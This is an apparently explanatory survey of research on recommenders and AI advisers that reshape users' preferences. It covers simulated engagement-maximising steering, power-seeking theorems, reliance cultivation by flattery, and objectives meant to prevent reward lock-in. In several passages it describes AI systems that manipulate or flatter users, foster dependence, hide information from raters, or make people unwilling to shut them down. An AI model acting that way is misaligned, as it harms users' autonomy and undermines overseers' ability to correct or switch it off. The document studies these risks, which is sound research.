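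How randomly a user picks depends on where she is on the circle. Carroll and colleagues made choices less random around 80° and 270°, and least random around 270°. With an evenly mixed feed, a user at 80° would pick items worth 0.45 to her on average, while one at 270° would pick items worth 0.86. Users at 270° get more from the same feed only because they choose more consistently, so a recommender can raise this average by moving people there. The researchers say they built this in to show the incentive at work. They therefore assumed that more predictable users get more value from a feed, and tested whether training can exploit this.

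Users' preferences also drift, following a model that the researchers adapted from economics. In this model, people expect future feeds to look like the current one and tend to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy. All users start with preferences near 130°.

Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run, using reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. They then scored users' picks by the preferences users had at the time, by those they had started with, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations (the "natural preference shifts"). They also trained a penalised version of each recommender.

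| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one and gathered users in one region of the circle, far from where they began. The items they picked were worth nothing on balance, judged by their initial preferences. An item's value depends on its angle from the user's preference, so an item at 270° is worth 1 to someone whose preference is at 270° but −0.77 to someone still at 130°. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but much less strongly and as a side effect, because it wasn't rewarded for their later engagement.

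The penalty subtracts points when users get more value from their picks under the preferences they now have than they would have got under preferences the researchers considered safe. Because both of those are sums of engagement, the whole objective simplifies to

Current engagement + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

with equal weights in this experiment. The penalised long-horizon recommender did much better by initial preferences, at 6.21, but its ordinary engagement fell to 5.28. That is about 30% below the unpenalised version, and an operator that lives on engagement would notice the difference. The penalised recommender also had the highest total of the three scores, 16.05 against 6.33, but this is what its training had maximised.

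An operator could not read its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer them. They trained a neural network on simulated histories of what users had seen and picked, and used it both to train new recommenders and to evaluate them. When measured by the users' true preferences, the penalised recommender trained this way scored a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised one's total too high, at 7.17. An operator relying on such estimates might therefore choose the better recommender but underestimate how much harm the worse one would do.

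The "natural" baseline has its own problems. Even with random recommendations, most users drifted towards the other low-randomness region. A penalty based on this baseline also counts against any welcome change that random recommendations would not have produced, such as the opera lover's. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They also acknowledge that real preferences may not change the way their simulated ones do. The simulated users also had to pick something at every step, so they could never get bored and leave.

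The commenter's question about extreme content suggests a further test in which choices are equally random everywhere on the circle and the recommenders are retrained. The recommenders might still gather users in one place, because people who come to like whatever fills their feed are easy to satisfy for reasons unrelated to how randomly they choose.

### Whether steering beats predicting

Even if training can find a way to steer people, improving predictions may be easier and bring larger gains. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) accepts that Russell's argument holds for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubts that it applies to existing ones. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from noise and from the gains of showing people what they already want. The post also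 distinguishes changing preferences from giving information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may predictably click on its next ten videos, but her preferences haven't changed if she always liked that sort of thing.

Hardt and colleagues put an upper limit on what steering can gain. They define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by choosing a different algorithm. They then prove that

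Error with ordinary training ≤ lowest possible error after people react + 4LP

where L is how strongly the error responds to changes in the data. Suppose error is the share of choices that a firm predicts wrongly, and no algorithm it could use would alter more than one choice in a hundred. L is then 1, and steering could reduce the error by at most four percentage points. A firm with little power over people should therefore concentrate on predicting them.

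Large platforms probably have more power than that, since just moving an item to the top of the page changes what people click on. But influencing clicks doesn't necessarily mean changing tastes, and an operator can get predictable clicks in other ways. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward video makers for being consistent, which makes their audiences easier to predict. An AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf can make her consumption regular without changing her. Matz and colleagues found that agents made choices less varied when they picked items one at a time than when they picked a whole batch.

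Competition may limit steering as well. In one model that Hardt and colleagues study, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two firms offering equally good services can have none. But people in this model deliberately adjust their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Someone who doesn't notice her tastes drifting would have less reason to switch to a competitor.

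Steering can also make a firm's data less useful. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. A platform that has turned its current users into devoted viewers of series could misjudge what its next million users want.

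Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports on a theoretical model in which very accurate recommendations make entertainment dull over time, and a little randomness improves long-term satisfaction by helping people discover new tastes. A platform that depends on subscribers staying for years could then lose money by making them predictable. The Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues is consistent with this, since the improved recommender raised viewing time while people watched slightly more distinct titles. The experiment did not test for steering, but it shows that better predictions can increase viewing without narrowing what people watch.

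Russell's claim could still be true of a platform with a captive audience, a long planning horizon and few slots to fill. But the profit from making people predictable depends on the business, so one can't infer it from the fact that an algorithm maximises clicks.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Recent studies of real platforms come close to testing whether recommenders make individuals more predictable, but each leaves out an essential part of the test. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) used entropy to measure how evenly each Twitter user's retweets were spread over 21 political topics in a given year. Entropy became more equal between users up to 2017, then less equal again in 2018. It should have fallen for every user if recommendations were steadily making everyone more predictable. The paper attributes the changes to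 the interaction of users' behaviour with the platform's design, which includes the network of accounts people follow and the recommender. It has no comparison group without the recommender, so it doesn't show how much of the change the recommender caused.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) avoids that problem by using accounts whose interests the researchers set themselves. When they gave an account an interest in both a polarising topic and a neutral one, such as cooking, the neutral videos in some cases took over the feed almost completely. US politics and cooking, however, stayed in steady proportions. Some feeds drifted gradually towards an account's apparent interests, while for topics related to misinformation the drift was more often towards neutral content. These results don't fit well with a general push towards extremes, though a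 feed full of cooking could also make someone very predictable. But the accounts had no real preferences to change, so the audit can reveal what TikTok shows people but not how that affects them.

Ivan Vendrov, who had written about the dangers of recommenders in 2019, said in Sentinel's *Forecasting the future of recommender* that nobody yet knows how they have affected politics. Their effect on how predictable people are is also unknown. To test Russell's claim on a live platform, researchers would have to show that users became more predictable than a control group, that the change persisted when both groups saw the same feed, and that the platform's training had favoured the recommendations that caused it. The last step would probably require access to the platform's records.

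### Users who steer their feeds

Russell's argument considers how the algorithm influences users, but many users also try to influence the algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this on 750 people with a custom-built music player. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they were trying to improve those recommendations.

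Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked because they didn't want to hear too many others like them. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, partly to avoid being "pigeonholed". So people may notice that a feed is narrowing and resist it, at least when they understand roughly how it works.

Predictability is also harder to interpret when people deliberately manage their recommendations. Suppose Mara keeps separate accounts for series, books and languages, and opens whichever suits her mood. Each account looks predictable, although her evenings are as varied as before. A platform could therefore get all the benefits of predictability without narrowing what she does. The method of Carroll and colleagues would be hard to apply here because it assumes a known rule connecting what people like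 to what they pick, and people break that rule when, for example, they skip a favourite song to avoid changing their recommendations.

People also try to steer one another's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Some online movements ask supporters to boost work that they think an algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this can help when a recommender has learned too little about a minority with unusual tastes. If enough people with mainstream tastes promote something the minority likes, the recommender starts offering it to the minority. If they overdo it, the recommender misclassifies them as members of the minority and their own recommendations get worse.

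The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Most of the simulated readers of popular books added a few niche titles to their shelves, which considerably improved recommendations for the niche readers and barely affected overall accuracy. In the mathematical model, a successful campaign also benefits a platform that profits from engagement, because the people protesting against its algorithm use the platform more.

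## How this relates to arguments about power-seeking

Russell's claim about clicks depends on how a platform makes its money, but a broader argument in AI safety applies to systems with almost any goal. Money, information and staying switched on help with most goals, so a capable system might pursue them whatever its designers built it to do. Steve Omohundro set out this idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". If dependent or predictable people are also useful for most goals, many kinds of system might narrow Mara's future options, including systems that don't make money from clicks.

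*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats most of the commonly listed instrumental goals as forms of power, meaning the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. An agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so it can bring about every outcome that its destruction would, as well as others. Free information can't hurt either, since an agent can always ignore it. On this view, the instrumental argument is that most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that keeps its own options open.

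### The theorem

Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for agents in a Markov decision process (MDP). In a simplified form of their example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places, and it can stay in either place forever. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. Suppose shutdown and the two places are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in some order. The best outcome is in the room in four of the six possible orders. If the room had 99 places, it would contain the best outcome in 99% of the orders.

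The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes an agent could reach. It applies when swapping the labels on some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. For any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so for most rearrangements the best policy avoids it.

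The proof assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a policy that is optimal for its reward function. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that irregular randomness in the environment can keep the two sets from matching.

Seeking power is also not always optimal. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniformly random, the first action is optimal only a third of the time and is a detour in the remaining cases.

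### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The theorem counts rearrangements of rewards, and critics doubt that the count can predict what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The count is informative only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values instead. His example is someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. That person could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds many rearrangements in which a crime comes out best, without making the person any more likely to have had a criminal's values.

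Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the states. Suppose that, instead of shutting down, the agent can enter "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where it counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the room still has two places, the best end point is in Dreamland in 1,000 of 1,002 cases. If real agents would go there, designers could easily keep them out of trouble. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are so alike, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. The measures of human power had the same weakness when they counted a thousand series as a thousand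 goals.

Tarsney asks what one can predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, cares about something, and is as likely to value one outcome as another. He proves that if one option leaves open everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. But real decisions usually involve options that each open some possibilities and close others, and then which option the agent is more likely to choose can depend on what kind of goals agents tend to have.

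Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second choice lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it raises one to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

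An easily pleased agent prefers the first choice and a hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Nobody can say which choice a random agent is more likely to make without knowing how common each kind is. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of situations by power has this problem.

He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would do better without it, and coming close to it would be nearly as attractive. The instrumental argument is therefore more predictive for a system that might gain control of almost everything than for one that recommends television shows.

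### From the agent's options to Mara's

Both the theorem and Tarsney's results are about the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they "do not yet formally understand" when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Tarsney shows that it needn't disempower anyone, using the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'.

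An agent therefore gains by narrowing Mara's options only if her choices interfere with its goal or make the outcome harder to control. Many of her choices do neither. How she spends her evenings doesn't affect how well a program forecasts the weather. Her varied tastes may be hard for a ticket-booking assistant to predict, but it can ask her what she wants.

Mara can delete the recommender, which would interfere with almost any goal it might have. A system that planned ahead to avoid shutdown would therefore have a reason to make her unwilling to delete it. This is the most direct way the theorem could apply to changing someone's preferences, but it concerns only one of her options. Her language class would affect such a system's goal only if attending made her more likely to delete the system or took up time the system needed.

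Even an agent with a reason to narrow people's options might not do it. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The theorem doesn't establish how much harm to others an agent would accept in exchange for more options, which depends on all of the agent's other values.

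### Changing wants instead of closing doors

An agent that did benefit from narrowing what Mara does would still need a reason to change her preferences, rather than remove her options or work around them. Suppose it wants her to watch as many series as possible. If it got the class closed and she then split her evenings equally between series and reading, she would watch on 50% of them. After her year with the recommender, she watches on 90%. A strong taste for series can lead her to choose them over anything else she might do, including things the system has no record of, whereas closing the class removes only one alternative. She would probably notice a closure and complain, but may never notice the change in her taste. A system that can only recommend or advise may also have no way to close a class.

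Influence has drawbacks too. It takes time, requires people's attention, and can wear off, as most of the reduction in phone use did after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying for it. Adapting to Mara may also be easier than influencing or obstructing her. If she goes to the class on Tuesdays, a recommender can promote its new series on Wednesdays. So an agent would prefer to change her tastes only if influence is both easier than obstruction and more worthwhile than leaving her tastes alone.

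The last assumption is that no goal would be better served if people had more options. This is false as a universal claim, since a language tutor scored on its students' exam results does better when they go to class. The monopolist that Della Lena and colleagues describe also sometimes profits from teaching customers to like something new. Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's own options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

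This objection is stronger for an adviser that can act only through people. Suppose it can affect the world only through what Mara does with her evenings, and each of her three activities is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to it. If she follows any suggestion, the adviser can have her do the most valuable activity every evening, which is worth 3/4 on average. If she will only ever watch series, it gets 1/2 on average. By Tarsney's result, an adviser with unknown goals is more likely to choose the compliant Mara, because it could still have her watch a series every night if that were best.

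The same reasoning applies to her abilities. If she forgot her French and could no longer take the class, the adviser would have two activities to choose from instead of three, and the better one would be worth 2/3 on average. Such an adviser therefore has an instrumental reason to prefer someone who can do many things and follows its suggestions, but no general instrumental reason to leave her with one strong taste. Leaving her with one strong taste would serve an adviser with a fixed interest in series, or one at risk of losing her to a rival if her tastes remain easy to change.

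### Reliance as an investment

Oberman models how an adviser might come to have someone who does as it suggests. Reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, changes from one round to the next:

Next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds new reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Because of the factor (1 − reliance), each message adds less reliance the more reliant the person already is.

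In every round, the adviser either gives the most helpful answer it can, which builds no reliance, or sends a slightly less helpful message that builds some. Oberman calls the second choice cultivating. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Cultivating lowers that approval by c now, but as the user comes to rely more on the adviser, she second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher. Full reliance adds α to her approval of every message.

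Suppose the user starts with no reliance. One cultivating message raises her reliance by η, which adds αη to her approval in the next round and a little less in each later round as it fades. If the adviser multiplies the value of each later round by a discount factor γ, the message's future return is

γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

Cultivating pays if this exceeds c, which means that γ must be greater than

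c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman calls this the patience threshold. Always giving the most helpful answer is optimal for an adviser whose γ is at or below it. With c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. One cultivating message then lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. An adviser with γ = 0.90 values those later gains at 0.09, so it keeps giving the most helpful answer, while one with γ = 0.95 values them at 0.19 and cultivates.

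The second adviser cultivates reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time, and gives its best answers from then on. It stops because another cultivating message would increase reliance too little to make up for not giving its best answer that round. With γ = 0.99, it would cultivate reliance for 229 rounds and reach 90%.

The threshold is sensitive to how quickly reliance grows and fades:

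| Reliance built by a message (η) | Reliance lost each round (δ) | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1, so cultivating never pays |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The length of the relationship also matters. If reliance resets to zero at the start of every session, an adviser with γ = 0.95 and the original numbers never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

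Oberman describes reliance as the adviser's "analogue of resource acquisition". The adviser accepts a loss now for larger returns later, like a company that sells cheaply at first to win customers who will find it hard to leave. Reliance is also like money because it is useful for many purposes. Oberman proves that more reliance never reduces what the adviser can bring about, as long as it can recommend anything the user might have done anyway. Without that condition, more reliance can make the adviser worse off. For example, an adviser that can only recommend B but would benefit from the user doing A is better off when she ignores it.

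The argument does not need to assume which goals are common, because the adviser has one known goal, approval. Oberman therefore avoids the main objection to the power-seeking theorems. However, the result assumes that certain messages build reliance and that reliance makes people give the same answer more approval. Oberman does not estimate either effect from data.

The comparison with a resource also has a limit, because the adviser in the model behind the threshold never uses its influence to get anything else. Reliance raises approval directly, so the adviser would have the same incentive to increase it even if it did not have the goal of steering anyone. The adviser still gains power over the user as reliance grows.

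Planning may not be necessary. If c is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any adviser that gives later rounds some weight will cultivate dependence. If people prefer dependence-building messages to the most helpful answer, an adviser trained only on the rating of its current reply will send them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially distorting conversations above-average ratings. Those ratings don't measure c, because the conversations may have differed in other ways, but they make it harder to assume that c is large.

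### Relying on advice without changing one's mind

Oberman distinguishes reliance from what a person wants, using the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she still wants to go to the same places, but she follows every turn, couldn't reconstruct the route alone, and has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

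Relying on an assistant can make some futures as unlikely as a change of taste would. Suppose Mara still wants to spend a third of her evenings at the class, but follows an assistant's advice 90% of the time, and it always suggests watching a series. She then goes to the class on only about 3% of evenings, and her chance of going within ten evenings falls from 98% to 29%. If she stopped using the assistant and followed her own plans again, the chance would immediately return to 98%. If her tastes had changed instead, removing the assistant would not by itself restore them.

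The two can still be linked, since following someone else's suggestions for a year could lead Mara to like them. Oberman's model doesn't include this step. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who is told to take an odd turn, infers that there is traffic ahead, and picks another route.

A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. If the assistant praises Mara's good sense and tells her to go to the class she was about to leave for, her evening doesn't change, but she may be more likely to follow its next suggestion. Checking whether each message alters her behaviour would miss this added reliance.

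### When changing preferences is a form of power-seeking

A system that changes someone's preferences is seeking power if it does so to increase what it can bring about later. Examples would be a system that made people unwilling to switch it off so that it could keep pursuing its goal, and an adviser that built trust in order to use it for something else. Both cases require a system that plans far enough ahead and has few competing values, and the theorems don't establish how common such systems will be.

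For Oberman's adviser, power is closer to a by-product. The adviser builds the user's reliance to gain approval, and that reliance also gives it more power over the user. An operator could remove the incentive to build reliance by making approval independent of it, but this would not stop an adviser that pursued power for its own sake.

The simulated long-horizon recommender in the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues planned ahead, but it moved users' preferences to get more engagement from them, not to widen the range of things it could achieve. The recommender that retrained every month on Mara's latest habits did not plan, and changed her only as a side effect.

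Power-seeking isn't needed to explain how Mara's tastes changed over the year. If her new taste for series is hard to reverse, the recommender may even have less power over her than before. She reliably watches a series on nine evenings out of ten, but getting her to do anything else would now be difficult.

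## Objectives meant to keep a person's future open

Even if the operator of Mara's recommender would accept less viewing time to protect her future options, it would still have to decide which of her preferences to serve. A recommender that serves whatever she comes to want can succeed by changing what she wants. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it has helped to create or narrow. A recommender that sticks to what she wanted on the first day seems to avoid this, but it may hold her to those wants after she has outgrown them.

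Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't follow both instructions. If it were trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self, who asked for help, might be horrified.

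### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study this dilemma with their dynamic-reward MDP, in which a person's way of valuing things can change. In their simplest case, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob (not Costella's would-be doctor) some conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original preferences at the next step. Each set of preferences gives its own score to what the AI does:

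| Judged by | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| His preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but the Bob who has become one always wants to see it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to all the preferences he could come to have.

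Suppose the AI's score at each step comes from the preferences Bob has at that moment, as it does for a recommender trained to maximise clicks over time. Doing nothing scores 10 at every step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, while he still has his original preferences, and 100 at every step after that. Over two steps this totals 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so an AI that plans two steps ahead does nothing. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. Over ten it totals 800, compared with 100, although by Bob's original preferences those ten steps are worth −1,000. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

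Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can never go back after switching. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could before, then with a long enough horizon its best policy is to cause the switch. The gain continues indefinitely, so it eventually outweighs the one-time loss of reward from changing the person.

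Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem if the AI learns those preferences before they have changed. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him that way. If he lost interest by chance, the AI would draw him back in, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably say he wants to remain one. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages them.

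### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which they call notions of alignment, across several examples. Two examples show why an objective that works for Bob doesn't work for everyone.

Derek, a character adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't writing, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to dislike the life. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

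The table shows the best policy under each objective if Bob and Diana start out uninfluenced and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step, over a long period | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Those the person has at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Encourages him until the last step | Nudges her |
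| Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
| Those the person has at each step, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
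| One set chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| All those the person could have, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

The first two objectives reward the AI for changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues think the second, which counts final preferences, resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. That training gives the chatbot an incentive to win raters over by flattery or by hiding information.

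Three other objectives spare Bob but push Derek into a life he will dislike. An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can therefore end up changing them, if the person can only get what they want by becoming someone else. Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent this, and it also favours clickbait, which pleases people at first and disappoints them later. Carroll and colleagues count encouraging Derek as a mistake, but not everyone will agree, since people choose hard vocations they don't expect to enjoy.

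Choosing one set of preferences in advance works only if the designer chooses well, which is the original problem. The remaining two objectives neither harm nor help the person in these examples. The last one, which Carroll and colleagues propose and call ParetoUD, lets the AI act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. If both the earlier and the later Mara would rather watch a good series than a bad one, the recommender may suggest the good one. It may not do anything to make her more likely to attend the class if she would object under some set of preferences it could have given her. The more easily an AI can change someone's preferences, the more sets of preferences its actions must satisfy, so ParetoUD gives the least help to the people who are easiest to influence. Carroll and colleagues respond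 that if no action passes the test, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

Diana's case also rules out any formula that uses only these scores. Many people would want the AI to nudge her but leave Bob alone. But the two cases have the same scores and differ only in what the scores stand for, so any such formula must treat them alike.

This also affects compromises between a person's past, present and future selves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should choose by a weighted total of what these selves value. In Bob's case, the AI leaves him alone only if his original preferences get more than about 65% of the weight. With equal weights, it makes him a conspiracy theorist. Any weights that protect Bob also leave Diana inactive.

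### Later work on lock-in and limits

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Pettigrew's proposal as a reason not to freeze people's values, and model how a personal assistant could freeze them by accident. The assistant keeps a picture of the user's values, based on her past, and its advice draws her towards that picture. Her circumstances draw her towards the values that would suit her now:

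Change in her values = α × (assistant's picture − her values) + w × (values that suit her circumstances − her values)

Change in the picture = λ × (her values − assistant's picture)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how readily she adapts to her circumstances, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If the values that suit her circumstances move at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by

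Lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, the lag would be v / w. The paper's standard settings put α and λ both at 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant updated five times as fast, it would lengthen the lag by only a fifth. The gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v / λ, which doesn't depend on α, so an assistant that holds her back more strongly doesn't seem to fit her any worse. In the researchers' simulations of a sudden change in circumstances, users with strongly influential assistants stayed out of step with their surroundings and kept using the assistants.

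The model assumes that a person's surroundings determine which values serve her best, so someone who resists a bad trend counts as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral duty. Their partial remedy is to make the assistant update faster, but this brings back the other half of the dilemma, because an assistant that updates instantly serves whatever the user now wants. This does no harm in their model, where the assistant gains nothing by changing the user, but Bob's AI does gain from such changes.

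*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which changes in people's moral preferences an AI should follow. If a person's answers change because the person has stopped considering all the information, the AI may have reason to ignore the change. If the new answers reflect a better-formed view, the AI should follow them. The answers may look the same in both cases, so a designer has to understand why they changed.

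*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, criticises ParetoUD for making inaction acceptable in every case, and proposes a different approach. An AI should try to improve a person's well-being over time, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. Kanwal and Tran suggest five such limits:

- The AI should not set her short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
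- At the end of the period, she should still endorse what happened.
- Her preferences should not move too far from a baseline.
- Errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences should not grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should protect her options.

The limit on false beliefs can distinguish Bob from Diana because it uses information that their scores leave out. Conspiracy theories would typically make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. But the limit would protect Mara only if she had come to believe something false, such as that the class is dull.

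The first two limits have loopholes. Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, endorses what the AI did to him. If Mara still hopes to live abroad but watches series every evening, her wants conflict, and the AI could end the conflict by getting her to the class or by making her forget about living abroad. Kanwal and Tran intend the five limits to work together, but they don't say how strict each should be, and they don't test them on people. They present the framework as a starting point.

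### What four safeguards protect and what they cost

An objective can keep a person's preferences close to a baseline, which is how they would change without the AI's influence. This protects her from a system that gains by steering her. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty used such a baseline, and so does Kanwal and Tran's third limit. Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences with and without the AI, and limit both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. The sum matters because small influences can accumulate. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations made people's moral judgements more lenient or stricter, and that the changes had grown two weeks later.

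However, the sum counts a lasting gap at every step, so even a small permanent change, including a welcome one such as a new love of opera, would eventually use up any fixed allowance. Comparing *expected* preferences also misses some harmful changes. Suppose a recommender picks one of Mara's three activities at random and makes her devoted to it. Before it picks, her expected preference for each activity is still one third, so the measured gap is zero, although she is certain to end up with a narrow life. The fifth objective in the table would forbid this because it compares all the ways her preferences might develop, not just their average.

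A baseline also discourages good influence. A reader commenting on the blog post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* defends this as necessary to make sure that an AI's effects aren't arbitrarily bad, judged by the preferences a person would otherwise have had. But that can guarantee very little for someone like Derek, who would have gone on wanting the life that makes him miserable if the AI hadn't influenced him. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide if a person is already heading for addiction or violence.

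Heitzig and Potham propose maximising the range of goals a person could attain. This protects her abilities but not her tastes. It would give an assistant a reason to help Mara keep up her French. But it fits badly with people's wish to limit their own options. Alice asked her assistant to put some meals out of her reach, and an assistant whose only objective was to keep her options open would have to refuse.

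Kanwal and Tran would apply this protection mainly when the AI is uncertain about a person's preferences, so it could disappear when the person needs it most. A year ago, a recommender would have been very uncertain about what Mara wanted on a given evening. Today it can be 90% confident that she wants a series, partly because its recommendations have changed her preferences. The rule would work better if it depended on how uncertain the AI was about what she would want after trying the alternatives.

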